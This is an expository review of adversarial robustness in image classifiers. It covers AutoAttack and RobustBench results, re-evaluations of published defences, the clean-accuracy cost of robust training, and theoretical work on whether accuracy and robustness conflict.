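Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the tester has nothing to tune. It runs its four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks.

Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, the attack halves its step size and resumes from the best point found.

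Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) deals with the vanishing gradient. In its basic form this loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m-z_y}{s_1-s_3},$$

where m is the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, starting from those with the highest scores.

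FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas Auto-PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed region. FAB follows the gradients of the scores themselves, so it can work on networks where the gradient of the loss has vanished.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to a wrong label, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

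Each attack did much worse than the best of the four on at least one network. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with DLR. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the DLR attack. On another, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on all nine MNIST networks.

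### How far published defences fell

Croce and Hein retested 49 networks with deterministic defences, mostly from papers at leading conferences. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the one exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that required far more computation. They also ran nine tests on randomized defences. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

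The errors changed the order of the defences as well as their scores. These are four of the CIFAR-10 results at ℓ∞ 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
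| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |

In the published results, interpolation and bilateral training beat the method of Mądry and colleagues by about 20 points of robust accuracy, but under AutoAttack they are 8 and 17 points behind it. Both also had higher clean accuracy, so the inflated figures made robustness seem to reduce clean accuracy less than it did.

### Adaptive attacks

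An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs for a particular defence. A standard suite isn't tailored in this way, so it can overestimate the robustness of an unusual design, as it did for one network that Croce and colleagues describe. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Most of the late reduction came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and this suggested that the network's gradients were unreliable. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

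More recent cases involve small modifications to networks that were already robust. MeanSparse adds an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. A tester can attack it by computing gradients as if a smoother operation stood in its place. Another defence adds a block based on differential equations to an existing network, and adversarial examples made for the original network also fool the modified one. The public leaderboard RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 page list robust accuracies before and after the adapted attacks:

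| Modification | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

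The apparent gain disappears in all four cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original networks might also lose some accuracy under equally persistent attacks. But no evidence remains that the modifications helped.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey combined with a testing toolkit, collects further examples. One newer attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Defences that clean up each image with a diffusion model before classifying it also lost their apparent robustness once testers computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples.

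### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench is built around AutoAttack, and its rules exclude the kinds of models that AutoAttack tests badly. A model must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules mostly make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded designs.

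A new entry also needs a public paper and the trained parameters, so that the maintainers can repeat the evaluation. They can temporarily list a model without its parameters, but they mark it as unverified. Each entry shows the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, its lowest known accuracy under any attack.

Besides the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tracks for CIFAR-10 and the ℓ∞ track for ImageNet, RobustBench has an ℓ∞ track at 8/255 for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Other tracks have no attacker and measure average accuracy across types and strengths of common corruptions, which mimic changes that occur naturally.

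In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width, trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard, so both have risen a great deal since 2018. A WideResNet-28-10 with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

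*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top ImageNet entry on the leaderboard has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. The entry is a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse added. Its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, so an attack adapted to the model may well lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy for a robust Swin transformer of the same size, on a sample of 1,000 images.

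The highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% at 4/255, comes from outside the set of leaderboard models that Bunzel analysed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, and it is 11.4 points above the previous record. They adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short phase on full-size images with a three-step attack.

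### The gap to ordinary training

Robustness papers normally report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy it would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel tried to supply this missing figure for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench tracks, using two main kinds of baseline.

One baseline is the best published accuracy on the same dataset, whatever the network. It shows how far a robust model is from the best classifier that someone could use instead. The other is the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training, which should come closer to isolating the effect of robust training. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related one instead, such as the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16.

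The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Track | Models | Best published accuracy | Shortfall from best | Shortfall from same architecture, with proxies | Shortfall from same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 99.50% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 99.50% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 96.08% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
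| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 91.00% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The drop in clean accuracy is smallest for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. Bunzel attributes this to the weaker threat, and the perturbation sizes support that explanation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

These averages are an imperfect measure of how much clean accuracy models lose by being robust, because the leaderboard includes failed defences. Four of the 98 models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track have a robust accuracy below 2%. The largest shortfall in clean accuracy in that track, 54.8 points, is from a small five-layer network designed for provable guarantees. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, but almost all of its 32.64% robust accuracy is proven.

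The ten most robust models in each track trail the best published clean accuracy by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 5.7 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

For the best CIFAR-10 network, the estimated loss in clean accuracy depends most on the choice of baseline. Its 93.68% is 5.8 points below the record of 99.50%, 2.3 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, and 1.1 points below the ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. The last two baselines differ by 1.2 points even though they have the same architecture. With matches this rough, differences of a point or two are hard to interpret, including the two cases in which a robust model beat its matched baseline by about 0.4 points.

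Some robust models lose less clean accuracy by combining networks. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. It therefore gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robust accuracy. The trade-off is worse on CIFAR-10, where MixedNUTS has 1.5 points more clean accuracy than the top network but 4 points less robust accuracy.

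### Trend and extra data

On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2020 was 30 points below the best accuracy from ordinary training at the time, and the average one from 2024 was 14 points below. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 15 points for models from 2020, 6 for those from 2023 and 8 for those from 2024. The CIFAR-10 record for ordinary training has not changed since 2020, so the improvement there comes entirely from the robust models. Yearly averages also depend on which papers entered the leaderboard, and the five-layer network lowers the average accuracy for 2020.

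Extra training data accounts for part of the progress. RobustBench lists two versions of the same WideResNet-70-16, trained with the same method. The version trained without extra images has 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy, while the version trained with them has 91.10% and 65.87%. If 95.34%, Bunzel's proxy for this architecture's ordinary accuracy, is a fair baseline, the extra images also cut the gap in clean accuracy by more than half.

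A smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy, ahead of the larger network trained with extra real images. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, so it lists its leading network as using none. Bunzel's count, in which 26.5% of CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models use extra data, therefore leaves out models that added only synthetic images.

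Bunzel also computed baselines from only those ordinary models labelled as using no extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same on every dataset. The filter seems unreliable, because the filtered ImageNet baseline is still the 91.00% record set by CoCa, a model pretrained on a very large set of images from outside ImageNet. Bunzel warns that the labels, which come from the website Papers with Code, may miss some kinds of pretraining.

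### What the comparison cannot separate

Robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture can still differ in their training data and training recipe. Many robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, while their baselines come from older papers that used the standard training set. Some of the ordinary networks would probably do better with the same images, which would make the measured drop in clean accuracy larger. On ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used accuracies from an older training recipe, although better ones exist. Three of the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues describe were trained on a long modern schedule, with 300 passes through the data and strong augmentation. The ImageNet shortfall of 8.5 points may therefore be too low for such networks.

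The most direct way to measure how adversarial training affects clean accuracy is to train the same network with and without it. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did roughly this with three sizes of XCiT, an image transformer. Ordinary training gave between 80.4% and 82.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and the paper estimates that adversarial training lowers this by about 10 points. That drop is close to Bunzel's average, although the networks and training recipes differ.

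None of this means that robust networks must give up clean accuracy to become more robust than each other. In the ImageNet sample of Reznik and colleagues, whose main subject is how such networks compare with people, the order is the same for both measures:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
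| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The larger networks have higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The loss in clean accuracy appears only when robustly trained networks are compared with ordinarily trained ones, and theorists disagree about how much of that loss is unavoidable given the data.

Robust training can affect more than accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for a standard network, though rescaling the confidence scores removed much of the difference. The ℓ∞-robust networks were also worse at detecting when an image came from a different dataset.

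### A cheap index, and tests under several distances

To save computation, Talluri tested whether the attack-free RDI score could replace AutoAttack for a first screening. The version in *AUTO-ART* uses the vectors that enter the classification head. It takes the average distance between the centres of different classes, d_inter, and the average distance from an input to the centre of its own class, d_intra, and computes

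$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. A high score means that the classes form tight, well-separated clusters.

This index and AutoAttack ranked ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench similarly, with a Kendall τ of 0.82. Kendall τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed on about 41 of the 45 pairs. The index took about 12 seconds of GPU time per network, compared with 360 for AutoAttack.

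That figure may be wrong, because three of the ten robust accuracies in *AUTO-ART* do not match the RobustBench entries for the networks named, and instead equal the scores of other networks on the leaderboard. For example, *AUTO-ART* gives 71.07% for a network that RobustBench lists at 63.35%. If the names are right and the accuracies are wrong, substituting the correct accuracies lowers τ to about 0.56. If the index values belong to the networks whose accuracies appear, τ is about 0.87.

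All ten networks had also gone through robust training. An ordinary network can form tight clusters on unaltered images and still have no robust accuracy, and this sample could not show whether the index would identify such a network. Talluri chose the cut-offs for "high" and "low" robustness using the same ten networks, so no independent test supports those labels.

Talluri's other experiment measured the ten networks' robust accuracy under several distances. It was 12.3 points lower averaged over the distances than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under each network's worst distance. The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points. These ℓ∞-trained networks consistently did worst under ℓ1.

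The size of the drop depends on how large a change each test allows, and there is no natural way to convert an ℓ∞ limit into an equivalent ℓ1 limit. Talluri's ℓ∞ tests went up to 0.3, which is large enough to turn some CIFAR-10 images into images from another class. Still, an attacker who could choose the distance measure for each image would do at least as well as one who had to use the same measure for all of them.

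Robustness under one distance can still carry over to others. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter network only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet it beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points under ℓ2 and 13 points under ℓ1.

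## A constructed dataset where accuracy and robustness conflict, and image data where they need not

The robust networks on the leaderboard have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. One possible explanation is that the data don't allow any classifier to be both robust and as accurate as the best ordinary one. Another is that such a classifier exists, but nobody has trained it yet. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for the first explanation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a small artificial dataset.

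### One strong feature and many weak ones

The dataset has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

The strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, for example 95% of the time. Each weak feature is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 and a mean equal to the label times a small number η.

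Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only the sign of one weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if it falls at least three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. In general, this classifier's accuracy is Φ(η√d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which exceeds 99% whenever η is at least 3/√d.

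An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature that far toward the wrong class, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

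Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of size 2η or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The proof relies on attacked inputs of one class looking exactly like clean inputs of the other. Let α be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and β its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate on clean inputs is pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.

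When an input's strong feature is right, the attack makes its weak features point to the other class, so it looks like a clean input of that class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives the attacked input its original label only if it would misclassify such a clean input, which happens at rate β. By the same reasoning, it correctly classifies attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong at rate α. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pβ + (1 − p)α. Since p is at least ½, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which gives the bound.

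With p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

Classifiers can also reach the caps in between, if the average is practically never wrong. A classifier that uses the strong feature on a random 20% of inputs and the average on the rest has 99% clean accuracy (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 100%) and 19% robust accuracy. In this dataset, raising robust accuracy from almost zero to 95% lowers clean accuracy by about five points. More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

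Some of the same behaviour appears in real data. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they included pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered a network's clean accuracy from 92.2% to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% respectively. On MNIST, training against changes of 0.1 did not lower clean accuracy.

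### What the conflict depends on

The theorem applies only when the attack is large enough to fully reverse the weak features. If η is 0.06 and the attacker can change each feature by only 0.03, the expected average falls from 0.06y to 0.03y, and the averaging classifier is still right 99.87% of the time under attack.

An attack of that size also makes it doubtful that the correct label stays the same. In the example with η = 0.03, someone who knew the distribution exactly and saw a typical attacked input would favour the wrong class by more than three million to one, even if the strong feature indicated the right one. The original label counts as correct only because the input had it before the attack.

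Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a change "relevant" if it alters the true class and "irrelevant" if it doesn't. Liu groups the example of Tsipras and colleagues with the relevant changes. Changes of 8/255 to a photograph are irrelevant if people decide the true class. Liu also constructs cases where irrelevant changes create a trade-off, for instance because the chosen type of model cannot ignore such a change.

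The loss of accuracy also depends on how the data are distributed. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, studied two Gaussian classes without the extra strong feature. The most accurate classifier is also the most robust one only under a strict symmetry, which they think real data would never satisfy. But for equally common classes and small ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the most robust classifier's loss of clean accuracy is at worst proportional to ε², so halving ε cuts the worst-case loss to about a quarter. A trade-off can therefore exist for almost every distribution of this kind and still be too small to matter.

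Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, also derived an inevitable trade-off, but for a different threat. Their inputs are single numbers, and their attacker shifts the parameters of the input distribution. They measure how quickly accuracy changes in response, rather than robust accuracy against a worst-case change to each input.

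### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that an accurate and robust classifier exists for standard image data. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, they construct a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r.

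The classifier computes the distance from an input x to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. If x belongs to class y, its distance to y is zero and its distance to every other class is at least 2r. Moving x by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so the distance to y stays below r, the distances to the other classes stay above r, and the classifier still picks y.

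This is in effect a nearest prototype classifier in which every possible member of a class is a prototype. Ordinary nearest-neighbour classification compares an input only with the training examples, so it matches this classifier only in the limit of infinite data.

Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes, along with half that distance, which is the r in the theorem.

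| Dataset | Smallest distance | r | Usual ε in their tests | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

The last two rows leave out a few training images that were extremely noisy or appeared twice with different labels. The distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are smaller than those Risse and colleagues found with 10,000 images, as expected with a larger sample. The distances between test images and training images of other classes were at least as large as those between training images of different classes.

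Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated, because its Gaussian features are unbounded and the classes therefore overlap.

That is true of the distribution, but measuring a sample would not show it. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the artificial dataset with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Two inputs from different classes differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and their ℓ∞ distance is at least the largest of these 10,000 differences. The chance that the sample contains two inputs from different classes within 4 of each other is less than one in a hundred billion. The measured separation would therefore be more than 60 times the ε of 0.06 at which the theorem applies. On Restricted ImageNet, the separation is 36 times ε.

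A large distance between sampled images therefore can't rule out a conflict like the one in the artificial dataset. It does show that some classifier could be both correct and robust on every image in these training and test sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, and that extending the result from the sample to the distribution is an assumption.

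The better reason to think that a robust and accurate classifier exists is that people seem to be one. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue that people supply the labels that define the right answers, and that small perturbations don't affect their judgement. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people can be less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust and quite accurate, but a robust classifier may still fall a few points short of a network's clean accuracy.

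### Splitting the robust error in two

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a training method. They split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is one minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it. The equation is true by definition and doesn't imply that reducing one error must increase the other.

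They give an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between consecutive strips of width ε. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%. The classes touch, so this example also lacks the separation that Yang and colleagues require.

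The training method, TRADES, minimizes

$$\mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is large if some allowed change makes the network's output differ from its output on the original, so reducing it pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has no such weight, because it compares the output on the attacked image with the correct label.

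Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, or about 8/255. The two errors below follow from the accuracies they report:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 51.9% | 37.7% |
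| 1 | 87.0% | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas raising it from 2 to 5 adds about 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, going from the lowest weight to the highest added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

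The table covers one method, one network and one training set, so it isn't evidence of a limit on all classifiers. Yang and colleagues later improved both clean and robust accuracy by adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. With a TRADES weight of 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7% and robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%.

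### A formula for accuracy under perturbation

Liu goes beyond bookkeeping and tries to predict accuracy on perturbed inputs from two other quantities. Let A be the clean accuracy and S the stability, meaning the share of answers that the perturbation leaves unchanged, whether they are right or wrong. The predicted accuracy on perturbed inputs is

$$A\,S+(1-A)(1-S).$$

The first term covers right answers that stay the same, and the second covers wrong answers that become right when they change. If S is below ½, higher clean accuracy lowers accuracy under attack, and Liu concludes that training for accuracy cannot help a model with such low stability. The formula fits the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. The averaging classifier has A near 1 and S near 0, so its accuracy under attack is near 0, while the strong feature has A = 0.95 and S = 1, which gives 0.95.

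The derivation assumes that the classes are equally common, that the model predicts each equally often, and that right and wrong answers are equally stable. Liu states the result for any number of classes, but it holds only for two. With ten classes, a wrong answer that changes usually becomes another wrong answer. A classifier that guesses at random each time has an accuracy of 10% before and after the perturbation and a stability of 10%, but the formula gives 0.01 + 0.81 = 82%.

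The formula also suits random noise better than an attacker. Noise can turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck, but an attacker would leave a wrong answer alone, so the second term is zero under attack. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers retained, so for a given share, higher clean accuracy always means higher robust accuracy. The trade-off that Liu derives for unstable models therefore does not apply to the usual robustness tests.

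### Training methods and generalization

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, why does training not find it? Yang and colleagues looked at how smooth the trained networks were, measured by how far the output moved relative to a small change in the input. On CIFAR-10 the average worst ratio was 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with a weight of 6. The robust methods thus made the networks much smoother, as the theory recommends, but the networks did far worse on new images than on the training images:

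| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The robust accuracies come from a ten-step PGD attack, so they may be too high. But the gap of 43 to 50 points between training and test images is too large to blame on the attack. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to poor generalization and suggest combining robust training with the techniques that help ordinary networks generalize.

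Their experiments only partly support this. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy. The clean accuracy of every robust network also remained at least 7 points below that of ordinary training.

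A large generalization gap is also compatible with an unavoidable trade-off. Sampled inputs from the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues are so far apart that a flexible enough network could memorize them all robustly and then do badly on new ones. Training on more data would distinguish the two explanations. The loss of accuracy should shrink as the training set grows if poor generalization causes it, but some should remain however large the training set is if the distribution is the cause.

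Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set. With few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, but with the full training sets it reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They took this as support for their theory. They did not test training sets larger than the standard ones, however, and larger collections of real or synthetic images have since brought the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks much closer to that of ordinary ones.

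### What existence proofs leave out

Prach and Lampert show that a robust and accurate classifier can exist but be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. Each of their inputs has d − 1 large features, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large features. The tiny feature equals the label times a small number t.

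An accurate classifier is trivial to learn, because the sign of the tiny feature always gives the label. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It rounds each large feature to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applies the rule. But a learner who doesn't know the rule has to learn it from examples. If an attacker erases the tiny feature with a change of size t, the learner can only guess the label for a combination of large features that was not in the training data.

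With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction uses 22 large features. These have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training data cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can get more than 50.6% robust accuracy on average over all possible rules. A larger training set doesn't solve the problem in general, because adding a few more features offsets the extra examples.

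This dataset satisfies the condition of Yang and colleagues. Inputs from different classes differ in at least one large feature, so they are at least 2 apart, and the nearest-class construction is robust to changes up to 1. However, the construction requires knowing where all the members of each class are, and the learner does not have that information. A learner that must be robust here has to ignore the tiny feature, so it loses clean accuracy. A comparison of the trained classifiers would therefore show a severe trade-off, even though the ideal classifier is both accurate and robust.

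Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data would always solve the problem if all features are between 0 and 1. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size m, then ordinary nearest-neighbour classification reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of half that size, given

$$n \ge 37\left\lceil \frac1m\right\rceil^{d}$$

training examples, where d is the number of features. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, and with the r of 0.106 from the measurements of Yang and colleagues, the formula requires about 10 to the power of 3,074 images. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, and real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the true requirement could be vastly smaller. But the guarantee is of no practical use.

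CIFAR-10 has some of the structure that makes the artificial problem hard. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on these alone reached only 43%.

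They then removed only the components in between, keeping the first 16 and those from 513 onwards. An ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy, whereas a robust one reached 35% certified robust accuracy. The small-scale directions help an ordinary network generalize, but a robust network can't rely on them because small perturbations can overwrite them. This supports the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues proposed, in which networks rely on useful but brittle features, but not their stronger suggestion that robust features can't give the same accuracy. A robust network may need more examples to learn from those features.

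The amount of data did matter a great deal. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. The output of these networks can't change by more than the input does, which makes their robustness easy to certify. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy against changes of ℓ2 size up to 36/255. Adding computation without adding data helped much less.

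Networks of the same kinds could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set robustly, so lack of capacity was not the problem. One architecture also reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one training loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another. If each doubling of the training data added 5 points, raising the certified robust accuracy to 93.2% would take about 80 times as much data. That estimate is optimistic, because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, as they did on MNIST.

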